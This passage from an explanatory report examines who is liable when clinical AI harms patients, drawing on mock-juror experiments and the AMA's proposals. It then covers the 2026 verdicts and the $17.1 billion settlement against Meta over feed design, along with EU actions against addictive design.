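Testing helps only if a hospital acts on the results. The University of Michigan's hospital kept Epic's first sepsis model for more than three years after its own researchers published their evaluation of it.

### A place to report AI errors

In August 2026 ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, opened its error-reporting network to problems involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Hospitals already report some device malfunctions to the FDA, but ECRI's network could also collect problems with software the FDA doesn't review. If ten hospitals each report one odd alert from the same product, ECRI might spot a fault that each hospital had dismissed as a one-off. Like the FDA's reports, though, ECRI's won't show how often software fails and will probably include few missed diagnoses.

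### Why the doctor is liable

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it by acting in a way that a reasonably careful doctor would not, and so caused the injury. These rules developed around human decisions, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that traditional legal doctrines place liability on clinicians.

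Contracts can keep liability with doctors. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer of a screening tool for heart problems escaped liability in an Alabama case over a patient's death because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Leaving the decision to a doctor can both keep a developer's software outside FDA review and protect the company in court, regardless of how often doctors overrule the software.

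Courts have decided few clinical AI cases, so it is unclear how widely they will apply the Alabama reasoning. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts across the country are starting to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found people consistently considered doctors more liable than the AI vendor, the hospital that bought the software or the regulator. The researchers argued that because the doctor appears to control the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

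Radiologists are especially exposed to liability for diagnostic errors. In an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. The scan also remains available as evidence. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, said that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse an expert who missed it. Some hospitals now store the AI's findings permanently with the image, according to *Radiologist burnout*, which gives a patient's lawyer a record of any abnormality the software flagged and the doctor missed.

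### The penalty for overruling AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much such a record could matter. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit. About half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the others about one who missed lung cancer. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

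| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a problem the AI had flagged was in a clearly worse position than one who had used no AI. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist did about as well as with no AI. Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the defence. In the brain bleed case, learning that half of the AI's flags were wrong cancelled the disadvantage created by the flag, but the effect was much smaller in the lung cancer case. Many real tools produce flags that are wrong more than half the time, as Epic's first sepsis model did, so accurate figures might help a doctor more than they did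 here.

These jurors read a short description and decided alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and argues about the verdict, so the percentages are poor forecasts of how often patients would win. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned jurors to them at random.

A rough calculation shows the incentive this creates. Suppose a radiologist judges that a spot flagged by the AI on a lung scan has a 2% chance of being cancer. Ordering another scan costs the radiologist nothing. But if one in ten patients with a missed cancer sues, and juries decide as they did in this experiment, dismissing the flag carries an expected payout, at the radiology average, of 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.787 × $344,197, or about $540. Without an AI flag on record, the same judgement would carry one of about $450.

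Most of this pressure to order a scan exists without AI, but software that marks hundreds of harmless spots adds decisions that a radiologist reading alone might never have faced. Malpractice insurance would pay most claims, but a lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time and damages their reputation. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, which would raise costs and frighten patients.

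Penalising doctors for overruling software may prevent more errors than it causes if the software is more accurate than they are, as formulas often were in the studies that Meehl collected. But malpractice cases are a biased sample of overrides. Juries hear about the radiologist who wrongly dismissed a flag, but rarely about one who correctly dismissed 50 and spared those patients a biopsy. Jurors would therefore tend to penalise overrides even where doctors were usually right to make them.

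Radiologists may be less likely to be found at fault if they read a scan twice. In a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein's team gave nearly 300 mock jurors the same brain bleed case, in which AI flagged the scan and the radiologist called it normal. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, about 75% faulted the radiologist for reading the scan only once, after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result might also reduce automation bias. But a second reading takes time, and saving radiologists' time is one of the main reasons to buy the software.

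### Following AI into unusual treatment

Legal scholars feared that doctors would ignore good AI advice whenever it departed from the usual treatment, because malpractice law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the US and Germany.

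Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received makes the effect of the AI's advice easier to see:

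| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

US adults rated a doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended the same dose, whether that dose was standard or unusual. They rated giving the standard dose 0.29 points more reasonable than giving the unusual one. A doctor who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice therefore seemed about as reasonable as one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose.

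The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. The doctors rated an unusual dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it. For the standard dose, the AI's agreement made no statistically significant difference. The doctors all came from four university hospitals, and the researchers recruited fewer than they wanted.

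Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally considered even the least popular decision reasonable. But like Bernstein's, the results suggest that potential jurors usually judge a doctor more favourably for following the AI, and never clearly less favourably.

*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of Romanian adults, summarises earlier research on whom the public blames for harm in AI-assisted care. People held doctors mainly responsible, but they blamed institutions more when AI was involved than when it wasn't. That could make hospitals more cautious about buying software. It could also encourage them to insist that a doctor approves every output, so that someone else shares the blame. Being blamed in a survey doesn't make a hospital legally liable, so the effect on its costs is uncertain.

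### The proposed liability shield

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants to change these rules. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover another's legal losses. In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient.

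The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that AI vendors should be liable for their products' errors, and that hospitals and insurers should share responsibility when they require doctors to use a product. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough insurance and to publish their products' performance and limitations.

The case for holding the vendor or hospital liable instead of the doctor is strongest where the doctor has no realistic way to catch the error. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results. If the hospital requires the doctor to use the system and the doctor can't see those inputs, suing the doctor does little to prevent the next mistake. The vendor or the hospital could fix the system's connection to the laboratory.

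If a law made vendors pay for losses from AI errors that doctors' insurers currently cover, vendors would have more reason to test their software. But if it protected doctors and left vendors' contracts unchanged, patients could bear the whole loss, and nobody who might have prevented it would pay anything. The maker of IDx-DR already accepts liability for its software's readings, so vendor liability is workable for at least some products.

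Shielding doctors from liability could also make them less careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the concern that clinicians who share responsibility with developers and hospitals may scrutinise the AI's advice less closely. This objection is serious if doctors catch many of the software's errors, but weaker if they mostly approve whatever it recommends, because lawsuits then punish them without protecting patients.

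Hospitals and device makers would each prefer that someone else take responsibility for monitoring clinical AI. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the software's performance, arguing that opaque systems make faults hard for a hospital to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework, but such a framework would not cover clinical AI that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

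Patients may not even know that AI was involved in their care. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that doctors should have to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. It compares this to the existing duties to tell them when a different surgeon will operate or a trainee will take part. The proposed rule would not give patients a right to refuse the AI or to have it explained. But a patient who knew that software had helped read her scan could ask what it found and learn, before any lawsuit, whether her doctor had overruled it.

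## 2026: Verdicts and settlements over feed design

A patient harmed by a misread scan can sue the doctor, but people in the United States who believed a social media feed had harmed them were rarely able to sue the company, because a 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users post. In 2026 two juries nevertheless found against Meta, which then agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion.

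### How plaintiffs got around Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a newspaper prints a reader's libellous letter, the victim can sue the newspaper, but if the reader posts the letter on Facebook, the victim can sue only the reader. Congress passed the law partly because a court had ruled in 1995 that a service that removed some offensive posts was responsible for the ones it missed, which gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

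Ranking doesn't fit this scheme neatly, since Facebook decides who sees posts that other people wrote. Most courts have treated arranging posts as part of publishing them. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed. It held that TikTok was speaking for itself when it recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died copying it. The Supreme Court had avoided the question a year earlier.

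Plaintiffs can sidestep much of this dispute by suing over product design. A 2021 case about Snapchat set an important precedent. The app had a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. The parents of two young men killed in a speeding car said the filter had encouraged reckless driving. An appeals court let them sue because Snap had made the filter itself, and the alleged danger did not depend on what anyone posted.

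Plaintiffs can also sue over what a company told the public. A federal order reproduced by FindLaw let much of the states' case against Meta go ahead, including the claim that the company had spent years deceiving people about the risks of addiction and mental harm to minors. Section 230 offers little protection against such claims because it covers content posted by others, not the company's own statements.

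Courts have not allowed every claim about design. The federal judge in charge of that case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also oversees lawsuits by families and school districts. In November 2023 she allowed their claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but ruled that Section 230 blocked claims about ranking algorithms, endless feeds and the lack of default time limits. A California state judge hearing similar lawsuits in Los Angeles was more receptive, reasoning that such features could addict children regardless of which posts they saw.

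### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of the Los Angeles lawsuits to reach a jury came from a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded her $6 million and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In June the judge refused the companies a new trial, which left them to pursue appeals.

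Meta's part of the award is $4.2 million, or about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The verdict matters more as a guide to what other cases might cost. If 2,000 people won similar awards, Meta would owe $8.4 billion.

The harm is documented in a court finding, but that finding concerns one person and a whole set of features, including notifications and autoplay. The jury did not have to decide whether she would have been better off using the same app with a newest-first feed.

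### New Mexico: a finding of harm and an unchanged feed

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of making false statements about safety while knowing that its products helped adults sexually exploit children. In March 2026, after a nearly seven-week trial, a jury took less than a day to find that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and awarded $375 million in penalties (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

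Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. On 6 August he ruled that they were. He found that New Mexico was in a teenage mental health crisis and that the platforms were "a significant contributing cause". He ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to address the damage, on top of the penalties.

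The state had also asked the judge to make Meta remove features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling. He refused. In the passage that Hendrix quotes, the judge says that an order against Meta alone could damage its platforms "to an unreasonable extent", because other companies use the same features. He adds that the order might conflict with Section 230 and with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the features directly affect how content appears. He thought that legislators or the executive should set rules for the whole industry.

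The judge ordered other changes but left the ranking system as it was. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the state had won a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors.

The ruling therefore made Meta bear more of the loss but left it to decide whether to change the feed. A fixed payment for past harm gives Meta little incentive to do so, because it owes the same $567 million whether the feed becomes safer or more dangerous next year. Only the prospect of further lawsuits would give it a financial reason to make the feed safer.

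### What Meta agreed to in August

The states' federal case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Four states went first, seeking changes to the apps and roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). The privacy group EPIC noted that their case relied heavily on Meta's internal research.

Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several US territories. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement is not a finding of harm. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, after questioning the lawyers. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not take part. Texas reached a separate agreement, which brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's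 Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

Meta had reasons to settle besides the size of the claim. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media pointed out that the trial might have made more damaging documents public and put Mark Zuckerberg on the witness stand. She said she would have preferred the trial to continue for that reason (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

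The main terms for users aged 13 to 17, shown below, come mostly from EFF (2026), which opposes the settlement but quotes it at length.

| Subject | What changes on Instagram and Facebook | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages | Yes |
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps; videos of at least 22 minutes don't count | Yes |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours | Yes |
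| Like counts | Hidden on the teenager's own posts | Yes |
| Face filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Yes |
| Ranking | A newest-first feed from friends and followed accounts | No |
| Autoplay | A setting to turn it off | No |

A teenager can loosen these limits only by linking the account to a parent's, after which the parent decides. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology described autoplay as off by default, but EFF lists it among the optional settings. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that the agreement does not cover infinite scroll.

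The terms on face filters and like counts resemble changes Facebook had already considered, although Instagram's test hid like counts on other people's posts instead of the user's own.

The states also obtained default time limits and a night-time block. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that the families could not sue over the absence of these features, but a company can agree to changes that a court might be unable to order.

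Ranking changes least. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that making the newest-first feed optional was "a major missed opportunity", because few people change their default settings. If one teenager in 20 switched, and those who did spent 21% less time on the apps, as adults did in the 2020 election experiment, teenagers' total time would fall by about 1%. If the newest-first feed were the default and nine in ten kept it, the fall would be about 19%.

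However, Rosenblat doesn't think a newest-first feed is the right alternative. Users dislike it, and she argues it may do little for their autonomy. She would have preferred to let people choose the topics, accounts and kinds of content that the ranking favours. The 2020 experiment supports her doubts, since the newest-first feed showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report problems directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it does not otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. Outside researchers would then learn little about whether the limits work, even though the settlement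 is the largest test of such limits so far.

Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, said in the Kiowa County Press article *Education leaders react to $17B Meta settlement* that breaching the agreement could be contempt of court, for which senior managers might go to jail.

### How much $17.1 billion is to Meta

Bansal and Hendrix put the guaranteed part of the money at $12 billion. Calvert says about $5.3 billion depends on Meta's rivals, which would leave $11.8 billion guaranteed, so the two accounts differ mainly in rounding.

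The full $17.1 billion is 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue, or about a month's worth. Jackson compares it with three months' profit. Because Meta pays over ten years, the average annual cost is about 0.9% of that revenue, or 0.6% if it owes only the guaranteed $12 billion. If Meta paid that $12 billion in equal instalments at the end of each year, the payments would be worth about $9.3 billion today at an interest rate of 5%.

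New Mexico did much better for its size. Its penalties and fund total $942 million, or about $440 for each of its 2.1 million residents, while the states that settled are guaranteed roughly $40 per resident. This comparison slightly overstates New Mexico's advantage, because its case included sexual exploitation and Meta could still overturn the award on appeal. But the other states gave up the chance of a much larger sum in return for certainty and limits that a court might not have granted.

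The time limits may cost Meta as much as the payments do. On the earlier estimate, each 1% of users' time is worth about $630 million a quarter. Suppose teenagers account for 5% of the time people spend on Meta's apps, and the limits cut their use by a tenth. Total time would fall by 0.5%, which would cost about $1.3 billion a year. The real figure could be lower, since advertisers probably pay less to reach teenagers than adults, or higher if teenagers who leave don't come back as adults.

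### The clause about rivals

Meta bears that cost alone unless its competitors adopt similar limits. The settlement is meant to bring them in. According to Calvert, Meta owes the last $5.3 billion only if Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok each adopt similar daily limits, night-time blocks and age checks and each pay about $5.3 billion. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the rivals. If the condition is met, Meta must tighten its own limits further.

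The rivals can meet the condition by settling with the states, by coming under a law that imposes equivalent rules, or by complying voluntarily and letting someone verify it. The condition would lapse if a similar new app attracted at least 5 million teenage users who spent at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

An example with invented figures shows why Meta might want such a clause. Suppose two apps each earn 100 a year from teenagers. An app without time limits expects to lose 30 to lawsuits. An app with limits avoids the lawsuits but loses 20 in advertising if its rival has limits too. If the rival has none, it loses 40, because some teenagers leave and their friends follow, and the rival gains 30. Each app then earns:

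| | Rival has no limits | Rival has limits |
|---|---|---|
| App has no limits | 70 | 100 |
| App has limits | 60 | 80 |

An app earns more without limits whatever its rival does, so both apps go without and earn 70 each. They would earn 80 each if both had limits, but neither company will act first. A rule that binds both would leave them better off and protect teenagers.

The result depends on how much the apps expect to lose to lawsuits. If an app without limits expected to lose only 5, both apps would earn 95 without limits and 80 with them. Neither would want the rule requiring limits, and a company that blamed its rivals for its own lack of limits would be making an excuse.

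The clause is some evidence that the first version is closer to Meta's position in 2026. Within hours of the announcement, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections, even though Meta would have to pay another $5.3 billion if they did. The letter was also good publicity, and if Meta expected them to refuse, it did not expect to pay the extra money. Biedscheid, who had no reason to flatter Meta, had accepted three weeks earlier that changing one company's features could harm it unreasonably.

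Competition explains less about the company's earlier choices. Facebook took more than a year to stop rewarding angry reactions, then found that people used the site just as much, so fear of losing users to a rival was a poor reason for the delay. In August Meta accepted a first set of limits without waiting for other companies. Kelly Stonelake, a whistleblower and former Meta employee, agreed that the industry needs a common standard but asked "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

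The limits will also do less for teenagers if Meta's rivals don't adopt them. A teenager who uses up two hours on Instagram by nine in the evening can open TikTok, which has its own ranked feed, and might get no more sleep even though Meta loses the advertising income.

Calvert thinks the threat of lawsuits may persuade Google and TikTok to join, but says they could object to the price or the design changes. In November, AEI still described the full sum as one Meta would "potentially" pay. Critics worry that Meta has used a lawsuit against itself to write the rules for its competitors.

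### What the courts decided about cause

Meta's denial matters most on causation. The experiments described earlier suggest that social media slightly harms young adults' mental health on average, and no published randomised experiment has isolated the effect of ranking on teenagers. Critics of the lawsuits can reasonably ask how courts reached firmer conclusions than researchers have.

Part of the answer is that a jury decides whether something probably contributed to one person's illness, and it can consider that person's diaries, medical records and hours of use. A small average effect neither proves nor rules out such a contribution.

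Suppose 20% of teenagers would become depressed without social media and 22% do with it. Of every 22 depressed teenagers, 20 would have been depressed anyway, so social media caused the depression in only 2, or about 9%. A teenager who has to prove that social media more likely than not caused her depression should lose on those figures alone, though she could still win with strong evidence about her own life. Juries may also be too easily moved by a sympathetic plaintiff, which is a good reason not to treat one verdict as a measurement of harm.

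A state is in a better position than an individual plaintiff because it sues over the total harm. On the same figures, a million teenagers would have 20,000 extra cases of depression, and the state wouldn't have to identify any of them. New Mexico's public nuisance theory therefore fits the research better than an individual claim does. But the two-point rise in the example is invented. The real rise is hard to estimate, and a judge has no better data for it than researchers do.

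Neither verdict shows that the ranking system caused the harm. An app with notifications, face filters and messages from strangers could harm a child even if it showed every post in date order. A full trial would have been more useful on this point than the August settlement, because the jury would have heard evidence from both sides on what Meta's features do.

### Free speech and age checks

Other critics think the settlement itself will do harm. The limits apply only to teenagers, so Meta has to find out which users are teenagers. Within a year it must estimate the age of every user in the states that settled. New users who decline the check get a teenager's account after two weeks, even if they say they are adults. EFF argues that this threatens everyone's privacy and anonymity and gives adults nothing in return.

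The age check is one more decision delegated to an algorithm, and the settlement limits only one kind of mistake. Within two years, the software may mistake no more than 10% of users aged 16 or 17 for adults, but there is no limit on how many adults it may mistake for children. In medical testing terms, the settlement sets a minimum sensitivity for that age group but no minimum specificity. Meta could easily meet its target by having the software classify anyone who looks young as a child. If the software misjudged 5% of 100 million adults, 5 million people would have to appeal or accept a two-hour limit.

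EFF is also concerned about what teenagers will be able to read. Meta must keep them away from accounts that regularly post content in categories such as nudity and "restricted goods". This largely continues its existing policy, but Meta has used those rules to remove information about abortion pills and has applied them inconsistently to posts about breast cancer. State attorneys general can now take Meta to court if they think it has been too lenient, and that threat gives Meta a reason to remove too much for ten years.

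A teenager who wants more than two hours must accept parental supervision, which lets a parent see the usernames of the teenager's friends and of everyone who messages them. Many families will find that reasonable, but it could put a teenager at risk if, for example, they are gay and their parents are hostile.

Users have little chance of challenging these terms in court. Ruane told Jackson it was unclear whether anyone could, because the First Amendment restrains governments and Meta agreed to the terms voluntarily. Companies that have challenged state laws imposing similar rules have had mixed results.

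The objection is stronger against the age checks and content rules than against the design changes. Turning off autoplay or pausing notifications during lessons doesn't stop anyone from reading or saying anything, and EFF itself would welcome such controls for users of all ages if users could choose their own settings.

The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, welcomed the time limits but argued that protection should not depend on what a company claims to know about a particular child. It wants companies held responsible for what their systems do. A rule about the feed itself would apply to everyone and wouldn't require an age check, but Biedscheid thought a court could not safely make that kind of order.

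### Europe goes after the features

The European Union has addressed the features that the American cases did not. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that a feed harmed a particular child. Since 2023 the act has also required those platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling the user, so Europeans of all ages already have an option similar to the one American teenagers gain from the settlement.

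On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the act. It said infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false".

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram, and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU*, 2026). On 6 November it addressed content ranking and told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, which it said could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

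A preliminary finding is closer to a formal accusation than to a verdict. The company can see the evidence and reply or offer changes before the Commission decides, and it can then challenge the decision in court. The first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading verification badges, so it did not test whether the Commission can force a company to redesign a feed.

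The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta in 2025, that would be about $12 billion, roughly what the American settlement guarantees over ten years. The Commission could also fine Meta for each day it failed to comply.

The European approach also deals with competition more directly than the American settlement, because the same act covers Meta, TikTok and YouTube. The Commission must bring cases against one company at a time, so the first firm to lose could be at a temporary disadvantage. But if the Commission made both Meta and TikTok remove infinite scroll, neither could win users from the other by keeping it.
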